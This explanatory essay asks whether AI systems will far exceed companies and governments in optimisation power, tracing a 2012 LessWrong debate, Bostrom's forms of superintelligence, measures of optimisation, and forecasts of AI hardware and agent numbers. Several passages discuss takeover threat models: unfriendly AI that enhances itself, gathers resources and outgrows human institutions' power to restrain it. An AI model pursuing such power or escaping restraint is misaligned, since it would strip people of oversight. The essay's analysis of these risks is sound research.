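# Whether AI systems will far exceed human organisations in optimisation power

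## The claim and the 2012 exchange that framed it

Optimisation power is an agent's ability to steer outcomes towards those it prefers, regardless of the resources it uses. Humans have more of it than chimpanzees, and a large company or a state has more than any one of its members. Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the claim that AI systems will have far more optimisation power than companies, governments and research communities, as well as individual people. The main objection is that organisations own computers too and will use AI themselves, so much of what makes AI powerful will also make them powerful.

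Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) illustrates the scale with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, a group about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. These hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

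How far AI exceeds human organisations could affect whether people can restrain an AI that pursues the wrong goals. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, described the crucial risk as digital minds whose goals differ greatly from humanity's and which collectively have more optimisation power than humanity. Courts, regulators, competitors and armies already restrain companies and states, though not reliably. The same institutions might also restrain AI that only matched the strongest organisations, but they might not be able to restrain AI that far exceeded them.

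Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used the record of corporations to question the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. Corporations are powerful and have their own goals, yet humanity is still here. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that governments are the right comparison, because the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, just as they should come from the most powerful AI systems, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any corporation. Either record is a guide to AI only if AI ends up roughly as powerful as the organisations being compared, which is the point in dispute.

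### Benthall's objection

The idea that companies are a kind of artificial intelligence predates its use against the claim. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers set it out in April 2012 in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012). He started from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He argued that a corporation fits this definition because it has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out. It is also a different agent from the people inside it. Apple, for example, was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers counted databases and documents as part of a corporation's memory, but held that most of its knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members.

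In December 2012 Benthall, posting as sbenthall, used a similar idea as an objection on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worried about advanced AI. He was new to the forum, and he had in mind Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whose paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* came out that year. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

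Benthall summed up their position in four steps:

- Machines are getting smarter.
- A machine that becomes sufficiently smarter than people will have reason to enhance itself further and to gather resources.
- If such a machine is not friendly to people, the result could be a disaster.
- It is unlikely to be friendly unless somebody takes precautions.

He accepted the logic, but he thought the world was already full of superhuman intelligences in the form of organisations, which were competing for computing resources and were probably unfriendly.

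Benthall used "organisation" to mean a group of people coordinated somehow, together with the information technology they use. He argued that organisations are intelligent because economists routinely model them as having preferences and because they have a great deal of optimisation power.

Benthall's post quoted an earlier conversation with Muehlhauser about this. Muehlhauser had reserved the term "superhuman intelligence" for an agent at least as good as people at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals, from proving theorems to composing music and manipulating others. No organisation meets that standard. Some are better than the median person at digging oil wells, but they are not usually the best at writing novels or playing the stock market. Muehlhauser added that organisations inherit the limits of their members. People are not especially rational by the standards of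 cognitive science, and their brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

Benthall answered each point. He wrote that only skills relevant to an agent's goals should count, so an oil company's inability to compose music should not count against it. (Whether this is the right way to score an agent is a question of measurement.) He also argued that many organisations are good at AI research or pay others to do it, and that organisations do some of their thinking in warehouses of digital computers as well as in human brains.

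The last answer is the strongest, because Muehlhauser's example was a warehouse of computers, and organisations own nearly all of those. But the objection works only if the computers improve the organisation's own decisions and actions. A firm that fills a data centre with other people's videos does not get better at deciding what to do next. How much the computers help will also differ from one advantage to another.

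### The seven advantages

Under the post, Muehlhauser replied that he had stipulated a definition of intelligence and did not want to argue about the word. An anonymous commenter took the matter further. In Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper, the commenter pointed out, intelligence means efficient optimisation power across many domains. An agent that gets the same results from fewer resources therefore counts as more intelligent, and a giant company may score badly for its size. As for why AI would dwarf organisations, the commenter sent Benthall to section 3.1 of the paper, which lists seven AI advantages:

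- Computational resources: the skull limits the size of a brain, while an AI can run on as much hardware as its operator can supply.
- Communication speed: signals cross electronic hardware far faster than they travel along nerve fibres.
- Serial depth: neurons fire slowly, so a brain can get through only a short chain of steps in a moment, and a computer can get through a very long one.
- Duplicability: anyone with spare hardware can copy an AI, complete with everything it has learned.
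- Editability: programmers, or the AI itself, can change its code and try out the result.
- Goal coordination: copies of an AI can all have the same goal, while people who work together usually have some interests that conflict.
- Improved rationality: designers could build an AI that makes fewer of the systematic errors in reasoning that psychologists find in people.

Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that advantages like these may let AIs become "more intelligent than all of biological humanity". The word "biological" matters here because Benthall's organisations are partly made of machines, which a comparison with billions of unaided brains leaves out.

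Benthall replied to the commenter that an organisation's optimisation power includes whatever it gains from information technology, so the advantages "mostly apply just as well to organizations", and asked, "Do you see an exception?" The commenter did not name one, but answered that some organisations are indeed very dangerous, that unfriendly AI would be more so, and that Benthall was welcome to suggest a better way of stopping harmful organisations than building friendly AI.

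The list was open to this reply because six of its seven items compare a computer or program with a single human brain. Only the item on goal coordination compares groups from the start. Even if computers outperform brains, it does not follow that they outperform organisations, which have both brains and computers.

Sotala's longer list, also from 2012, has the same starting point. He defined a hardware advantage as any hardware beyond what a digital mind needs to roughly match the processing power and memory of one human brain. His four categories are hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of human thinking. Some of the entries have no clear counterpart among the seven. A digital mind might design new mental modules for itself, such as a sense for computer code that works as the visual system does for objects. It might also be free of boredom and fatigue. The operators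 of an uploaded human mind (a hypothetical copy of a person's brain, run as software) could save it while it was rested and eager to work, then restore that version whenever the running one grew tired. Employers can't do this with staff, although they can use software that never tires.

### Exceptions that others proposed

Other people in the thread did describe things that organisations cannot easily get from computers, though mostly not as answers to Benthall's question.

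One commenter wrote that organisations would work far better if they could brainwash their employees into caring only about the organisation's good. Benthall replied that they already try, with bonuses, stock options and, for states, national identity. The commenter took the number of methods as a sign that each works poorly.

Another exception concerned communication. One commenter estimated that people take in speech and writing at 60 bits per second at most, while the optic nerve carries about 10 million. If the parts of an organisation can exchange information only by talking and reading, they are badly connected compared with the parts of a brain. Benthall's counterexample was CVS, an American pharmacy chain that records customers' purchases through their store cards and mines the data to decide how to stock and price its goods. Hardly any of this information has to pass through conversation.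 The commenter replied that data mining avoids the communication limit by removing people from the process, so its results are only as good as the algorithms, and that once the algorithms come close to human ability, the company has an AI.

A third exception was about copying. A software firm can copy its product at almost no cost, but it cannot copy the engineers who wrote it, so training two people to understand the code takes about twice as much effort as training one.

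The most popular reply in the thread cited research by Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies, which found that profit per employee fell as the number of employees rose. Benthall did not think this damaged his case. He wrote that a company with diminishing returns can still be enormously successful, and that an AI might also face diminishing returns as it grew.

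As the discussion went on, Benthall narrowed his question. He agreed that computer hardware has physical advantages over brains, but asked whether an organisation, which can use both, has a much lower ceiling than an AI. This is a better question than whether organisations are already superintelligent, because it does not depend on how anyone defines intelligence. It also raises the large subject of how far each can improve itself.

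The objection also has a difficulty, which one commenter came close to identifying. The commenter wrote that human or machine intelligence will be the bottleneck in any organisation, so a superintelligent corporation will turn out to be one with superintelligent computers. If so, the corporation keeps pace with AI, as Benthall said it would, but it does so because an AI does most of its thinking. The people in it may add little, and they may not be in control. An organisation could gain all seven advantages and still leave its human members with nothing useful to do. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an alternative definition of ASI that fits this case, called "human obsolescence", by which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people.

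So "organisations will have AI too" can support two different conclusions. If people keep contributing something that AI lacks, a mixed organisation, in which people and AI systems share the cognitive work, could stay ahead of AI working alone. If they don't, the organisation's power is mostly the AI's power. That may still help with the risk if the people can direct the AI, but it would not show that human institutions have powers of their own to set against AI.

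### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gave the debate more exact terms. He distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that could do what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence could carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, much as some human tasks are beyond other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, according to the book as quoted on the EA Forum.

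A company most resembles the collective form, but no existing company meets Bostrom's standard. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, explains that companies can do work far beyond any one person if it breaks down into human-sized pieces that many people can do in parallel, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But they lack speed and quality. No number of people will ever write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

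The chess example fails under Benthall's definition, because if a chess program is part of the company that owns it, the company can play superb chess in well under a second. The operating system is a better example, at least while people still have to write some of the code. One reader of the article objected to the physicist example, arguing that a sufficiently clever arrangement of ordinary minds might imitate a greater one. Nobody has proved this impossible or shown how to do it, and adding average physicists is certainly not enough.

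Companies can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with their computers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can step in at once, but then Target has reacted no faster than a person would and has done no new thinking. The company's own intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to work out. The guide suggests that a fast single mind could do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything the collective can do, since it doesn't need to divide up the work or spend resources on communication between the parts. The guide considers one exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches in a group, but sets it aside because a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

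Bostrom did not think the three forms would stay separate for long. Each is better at some tasks, but any of them could eventually develop the other two, and all three could then do the same things. He also listed advantages of digital minds, similar to those from 2012. For instance, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and digital minds could share memories and, as copies of one another, have the same goals. A collective of such minds would divide its work among many members, as a company does, but its members would be fast and easy to copy.

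Early versions of such collectives now exist. An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that software connects to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until the task is done. In a team of agents, each works on part of a shared task, and they pass messages and files to one another. Often they are copies of a single model with different instructions. In 2024, OpenAI drew up five levels of progress towards AGI and put agents on the third. NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* described them as systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reported that the top level was "Organizations", meaning AI that can do the work of an organisation.

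Agents can operate outside the organisation that runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the Australian government on deploying agents across organisational boundaries. When agents from several companies work together, it is no longer obvious which organisation they should count towards.

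## How the power of an AI and of an organisation can be compared

Whether an AI is more powerful than an organisation can depend on the measure used. It also depends on which organisation the AI is compared with, and above all on what technology that organisation has.

### Optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Muehlhauser ran, proposed a way to put a number on optimisation power. The method in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) requires two things: a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, and a way to say what share of all outcomes any group of them makes up. If the number of outcomes is finite, simple counting will do. The formula is then:

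optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that gets the second best of eight possible outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. Each additional bit halves this fraction.

Suppose a company and an AI each try to design the longest-lasting battery they can. The company's design is in the best millionth of all possible designs, so it scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. The AI's design is in the best billionth and scores about 30. Someone who drew designs at random would need about a thousand times as many draws to match the AI as to match the company. But if the company's battery lasts ten hours and the AI's lasts ten hours and one minute, hardly any customer would care. In another design problem, the same ten-bit difference might separate a battery that lasts ten hours from one that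 lasts a month.

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that an AI is not to be feared if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem, which leaves little room for improvement. Another gave an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. On a problem like that, an organisation could be far behind an AI in bits and still find a solution almost as good.

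The obvious fix is to count how much the agent values each outcome as well as how it ranks them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains why this is difficult. Utility, the number that decision theorists use for the strength of a preference, has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it shouldn't change the measure either. One candidate measure counts utility upwards from the worst possible outcome, but adding a catastrophe to the list of outcomes can push that score close to zero, even if the catastrophe has no chance of happening. Another candidate, based on work by John Wentworth, gives twice as many bits when the utilities double. The post doesn't find a measure that avoids these faults.

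The score also depends on a baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing. A commenter on the same post noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and thought that finding the right baseline was nearly the whole problem. The choice matters for organisations too. A supermarket chain that earns a billion dollars gets a high score if the baseline is a person with no shops, but not if it is the same chain carrying on as it did last year.

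Optimisation power therefore mixes up wealth with intelligence. In one example from the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and gains far more optimisation power than Einstein, though he is no cleverer than before. Yudkowsky answered this kind of worry by saying that he defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, not as bits in a single domain. Muehlhauser and Salamon later used the same definition. However, wealth should count when the question is whether people could restrain an AI, because a state can get its way by outspending everybody.

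An agent with a low score can still be dangerous. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It scores about one bit, because half of the ordinary outcomes meet that goal equally well. It would score the same if it vaporised the coin and then built a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin was gone.

Optimisation power also depends on opposition. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter pointed out that a simple algorithm may have immense optimisation power when left alone, and almost none once competent agents try to stop it. Another suggested replacing the formula with a contest: put several optimisers in a room and see whose goal is achieved. This works as a ranking only if much stronger optimisers nearly always win. Companies are always in a contest of this kind. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*,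 an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, lists the rivals, alliances, governments and trading partners around each company, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. A company earns its profits despite this opposition, whereas an AI's test score usually comes from a task in which nobody was trying to stop it, so the two are not directly comparable.

Yudkowsky accepted that nobody will be able to calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems. He offered the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. In practice, researchers have to choose particular tasks and compare AIs and organisations by success, time and cost on them.

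### Which tasks should count

Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that the comparison should count nearly all the skills that people have. Benthall's *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* (2012) replied that only skills relevant to an entity's own goals should count.

Benthall was right that an oil company's failure to write good novels has no bearing on its power. But his rule overstates the power of anything with narrow goals. A chess program has every skill relevant to winning at chess, yet is no threat to a government. An agent that pursues its goals against opposition will also need skills it did not expect to need. An oil company may suddenly have to fight a lawsuit, a hostile takeover or an attack on its computers. Versatility is therefore useful. But organisations have more of it than Muehlhauser allowed, because they can hire people with the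 skills they lack, as an oil company could pay a composer to write a symphony.

According to Arbital, hiring more people helps most when many people can share the work. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because an aircraft has thousands of parts for different people to work on. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it probably could not have played much better than its strongest employee or beaten the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of people who chose their moves together over the internet. Arbital considers corporate strategy more like Go than aircraft design, and holds that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, though this judgement is based on general experience rather than a trial.

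The year in the Go example matters because by 2016 a program, AlphaGo, played better than any human. A company can now win at Go by running software of that kind, even if its employees play no better than before.

A measure that includes every task avoids arguments about which tasks to choose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposed one in 2007 that is now called the Legg-Hutter score. They imagined every environment that a computer program could simulate, each with its own rule for giving out rewards. An agent's score is the average reward it would earn across all of them, with more weight on simpler environments, which are those that a shorter program can produce. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so ten extra bits cut the weight to about a thousandth.

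Nobody can compute this score, because there are infinitely many environments and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for each one. The score also depends on the programming language, because a task that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another. Hibbard (2008) showed that the score is biased unless the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, is constrained. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a simplified version. Such results show that no method does better than any other when every possible problem counts equally. One agent can therefore outperform another only if some tasks count for more than others, which is what Muehlhauser and Benthall disagreed about.

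*From AGI to ASI* does not try to calculate the score either. It uses the idea to support a rougher picture, in which intelligence rises continuously from human level through ASI to AIXI, a mathematical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no computer can run. The paper accepts that the tasks could be limited to those of current or future human interest. Even then, a single average can hide large differences between tasks, since a system may be far above people at some and below them at others.

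### The efficiency test

One can also compare an agent with its critics. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to a person in a given domain if the agent never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict.

Efficiency relative to a person has two parts, one concerning beliefs and the other actions. An agent is epistemically efficient if the person cannot tell in which direction its estimates will be wrong. For example, a superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but nobody should be able to say beforehand that it will guess 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the guess. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one the person can think of.

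The share prices of large companies come close to epistemic efficiency over short periods. The prices are often wrong, but almost nobody can reliably predict a 10% move in the coming month. A good chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should assume they have missed something.

Companies fail this test because outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. A company's share price commonly rises just after it dismisses its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors already knew was a mistake. The investors had no way to profit from correcting the mistake, so it could last for years. Few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Arbital adds that economic theory does not predict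 that companies will be efficient. If they were, a government could get the best nuclear power plant imaginable just by offering a company a well-written contract. The page concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. It gives no figures on how often companies make such mistakes, but they fail the test if they regularly make predictable ones, and business history has many examples.

In the discussion under the page, one commenter agreed that a corporation is not a superintelligence in this sense, but thought this mattered little for the comparison with AI. Few arguments about superintelligence depend on an AI being smarter than people in every way. A system that is smarter in only some ways may already be very dangerous or very valuable, and neither the danger nor the value changes suddenly when the last human advantage disappears. The only fundamental change at that point is in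 how hard it is for people to do anything useful. The commenter did think that aligning AI with human values matters much more than aligning organisations, but for reasons unrelated to whether corporations are efficient.

The answer to this comment defended the expectation that any agent with enough cognitive power will be efficient. Efficiency also gives a quick reply to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish when they can easily think of a better plan. But the answer conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

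The commenter was right that an agent can be dangerous even if its mistakes are predictable. A nuclear-armed state makes mistakes that its own citizens can predict, but it can still destroy cities. The test does help show whether an agent's opponents have a chance to counter it. Regulators and competitors can prepare for a company's errors when they can predict them, and they could do the same with an AI whose errors were predictable, however powerful it was in other ways.

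### Google DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a standard that refers directly to organisations. Existing AI is already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be too. An ASI has to be superhuman at virtually everything, so AlphaGo, which only plays Go, does not qualify. A system that equalled human experts at everything without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI. One ASI may consist of millions of copies working at once, so an AI collective can count as a single system.

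To count as ASI, an AI must reliably outperform the imaginary group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in at most about a tenth of the time.

For a group of 20,000, this comes to 200,000 years of expert work, and the AI has one year to beat the result. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the group puts in 400 million hours. A program running nonstop works 8,760 hours a year, so about 46,000 copies, each working at the pace of one expert, could match that total in a year. At ten times that pace, about 4,600 copies would be enough. But equal hours do not guarantee an equal result, because more copies may not speed up a problem in which each step depends on the one before.

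*From AGI to ASI* uses an idealised group of experts as its standard. The standard is the best that a large group could achieve if it recruited from the whole human population and coordinated well, whether the answer came from the group or from its best individual. Meeting it is harder than matching any existing company, because real organisations cannot hire everyone they want and lose time to meetings and internal politics.

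Limiting organisations to the tools of 2010 makes the comparison easier. Organisations in 2010 already had search engines, large databases and cloud computing, but not language models that could write software or prove theorems. The comparison needs a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a limit on tools, a group of people could always match an ASI by first building one and giving it the task, so no system could ever count as superintelligent.

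Fixing the date is a reasonable solution for a definition, but it doesn't answer Benthall's objection, because it excludes the newest part of an organisation's information technology. An AI could meet Google DeepMind's standard and still lose to a company that uses the same AI. It could also outperform every existing company without meeting the standard, because no real group coordinates as well as the imaginary one.

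*From AGI to ASI* also gives a stricter definition, human obsolescence, under which an AI is superintelligent once adding people to it no longer helps, so the definition needs no date. This bar could be much higher than the first, because people may be able to use AI to extend their own abilities far into the range of ASI. The paper prefers its first definition, partly because the word "obsolescence" is misleading. Even if people could add nothing to the AI's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

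### Three comparisons

"AI against organisations" can refer to three different comparisons, which can have different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large group of experts with 2010 technology solves 10 of 100 hard research problems, an AI working alone solves 40, and a similar group of experts using that AI solves 45. It would be true that AI far exceeds organisations, since the AI solves four times as many problems as the group with 2010 technology. It would also be true that organisations are still ahead, since the group using the AI solves more than the AI alone.

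**AI against organisations with older technology.** Google DeepMind makes this comparison, and the imaginary score is 40 to 10. An example is an AI solving a problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades without AI. Such a result is evidence of how far AI has moved beyond what human institutions could do unaided, but it cannot show that AI would beat those institutions once they have AI too.

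**AI against mixed organisations.** The score for this comparison, which is the one Benthall's objection is about, is 40 to 45. If both sides have the same AI, the organisation should in principle never do worse, because its members can always leave the AI to work alone. In practice, they may slow the AI down or overrule it when it is right, so trials of people working with AI are useful evidence. The result will also change if the organisation's AI is weaker than the one it faces.

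**Mixed organisations against those without AI.** The mixed organisation solves 45 problems and the one without AI solves 10. A company that adopts AI and overtakes its competitors shows that at least some of the AI advantages carry over to mixed organisations, but not how much the people contributed. Its lead would be the same if the AI had solved all 45 problems and the staff had only passed on the answers.

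## Theoretical arguments from size and speed

Muehlhauser and Salamon's list of AI advantages begins with computational resources, communication speed and serial depth. All three come from the hardware an AI runs on. An organisation can buy the same hardware, but its staff would think no faster, so the benefit depends on how much of its work has to wait for people.

### Computational resources

The human brain, which has to fit inside a skull, has 85 to 100 billion neurons. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage in which Bostrom noted that people can keep only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, while a computer's working memory grows with its hardware.

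Size matters to some extent. Human brains are about three and a half times as large as those of chimpanzees, and Sotala cited studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But size alone is not enough, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a human one. The same applies to computer hardware. *From AGI to ASI* notes that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on nearly all serious problems, including chess, and that most breakthroughs have come from better ways of searching.

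Nobody knows how much hardware is equivalent to one brain. Sotala collected estimates ranging from 10¹¹ arithmetic operations a second, for an AI that can use any method, to 10²⁵ for a faithful copy of a particular brain. Comparing neurons with transistors therefore can't show how many human-level minds would fit in a data centre. It is more useful to work out how many copies of an existing AI model the hardware can run and how much work each copy does.

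### Communication speed

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave 75 metres a second as the top speed of signals in the brain, and Bostrom gave 120. Computers can send signals at close to the speed of light, which is 300 million metres a second.

Suppose any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a question and an answer within a hundredth of a second. The signal then has five thousandths of a second to travel each way. At 120 metres a second, it covers 60 centimetres in that time, so the mind can't be much larger than a beach ball. At the speed of light, it covers 1,500 kilometres. Bostrom calculated that an electronic mind the size of a dwarf planet could meet this condition.

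Real data centres are far from this limit. *From AGI to ASI* lists two obstacles: the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory, and the difficulty of connecting thousands of chips at high speed. As models grow, moving data can take longer than computing with it.

An organisation's computers exchange data in the same way as an AI's, so they have the same speed advantage, but the people who have to read the results don't. A 5,000-word report crosses the Atlantic in a fraction of a second, but someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes to read it. If four managers have to approve it one after another, their reading alone takes 80 minutes.

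The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that this narrow channel also benefits people. Because they can take in and pass on so little, they have to compress what they know into general ideas. A machine with fast connections has less need to do this and may not learn how. Training on human writing gives AI models many ready-made general ideas, but *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether that is enough.

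### Serial depth

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a chain of neurons can complete about 100 sequential steps in half a second. The estimate that fast mental operations, such as recognising a face, take about 100 steps comes from this limit. A 2-gigahertz processor completes a billion cycles in that time, which gives Bostrom's ratio of ten million to one.

The difference matters most when each step needs the result of the one before. In long division, for example, nobody can work out the third digit of the answer before the second, so splitting the work among more neurons or more people doesn't help. People can, however, take longer and write down intermediate results. An hour is long enough for 720,000 firings in a row, so the limit of 100 steps applies to snap judgements, not to everything a person can work out.

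Human organisations also get this advantage in full for calculations that people know how to program. A delivery company can use ordinary software to plan routes, which takes a long series of steps that no employee could do by hand. Ordinary software can't do the company's general thinking, such as deciding whether to enter a new market, so fast serial thinking of this kind requires an AI.

### Component speed and thinking speed

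A neuron firing and a processor cycle don't do the same amount of work, and nobody knows how many cycles it takes to produce one human thought. The difference in their speeds therefore doesn't establish that an AI could think ten million times faster than a person.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to allow for the difference between transistors and neurons by supposing that transistors need 1,000 operations in a row to do the work of a single neural spike. Transistors switch billions of times a second and even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, so a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The calculation concerns what is physically possible with chips that existed in 2025, and doesn't predict the speed of any actual AI.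 It assumes that engineers know which circuits to build, and it leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire.

Today's language models work very differently from this imaginary device. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on the ones before it. At three-quarters of a word per token, a model writing 100 tokens a second would produce 4,500 words a minute, about 100 times as fast as someone typing 45 words a minute. At this rate, a 2-gigahertz chip goes through 20 million cycles for every token. The chip spends much of that time fetching the model's billions of internal numbers from memory. The model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives an answer.

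AI models read faster than they write because they can process many tokens of an existing text at the same time. According to *From AGI to ASI*, current models can read several books in seconds. A person reading at 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours to read one book of 100,000 words, so the models are thousands of times faster.

Finished projects give a better idea of working speed. In an example from the same paper, AI converted Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is at least 25 lines a minute, day and night. A programmer who typed a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 174 working days to type that much. An AI ten million times faster than this programmer would have finished in half a second. The rate of 25 lines a minute is also for a whole system, since many agents can share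 work of this kind.

### How many AI workers the hardware can run

Even if each AI worked only at human speed, a large enough number of them could outwork any company. *From AGI to ASI* estimates how fast that number could grow from three trends:

- A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
- Investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year.
- Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year.

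Yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that treats better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Ten years of growth at the rounded rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI that can run today, the world could run more copies than there are people. Even if investment stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. A workload that costs $1 billion now would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

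In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reached a higher figure, concluding that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiplied 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware by a tenfold yearly improvement in the efficiency of running models. Over five years, 25-fold yearly growth compounds to nearly ten million-fold, compared with 100,000-fold for tenfold yearly growth.

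The growth rate of AI computing capacity also depends on what one counts. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI that the peak computing power of all AI chips sold so far grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure is higher because newer chips also have better memory and connections. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

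Prices have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

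Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run. They started with forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, and calculated how many chips it could equip. They estimated that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, with an upper bound of nearly two billion on cheap models. A hundred million agents working nonstop would work as many hours as 438 million people working 2,000 hours a year.

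### Limits of the extrapolation

The number of hours AI systems work does not measure how much useful work they do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Extra agents may not make up for this. Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that they add speed but much less ability on the hardest problems.

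The price figures have a similar weakness. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists some acknowledged limits of the same price study: it has only three years of data, companies may train models specifically for the tests, and real customers don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article added that finished work also requires retries, checks and often a person to approve the result, and expected the price of all this to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score.

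Prices also fall more slowly with time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance drops 66% a quarter at first (75-fold over a year), but only 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold over a year). One possible reason is that a company can charge extra until competitors catch up.

Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily mean more AI workers, because developers can spend the savings on larger models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running tests on AI models had stayed level or risen as the models grew, even though the price of a given level of performance was falling.

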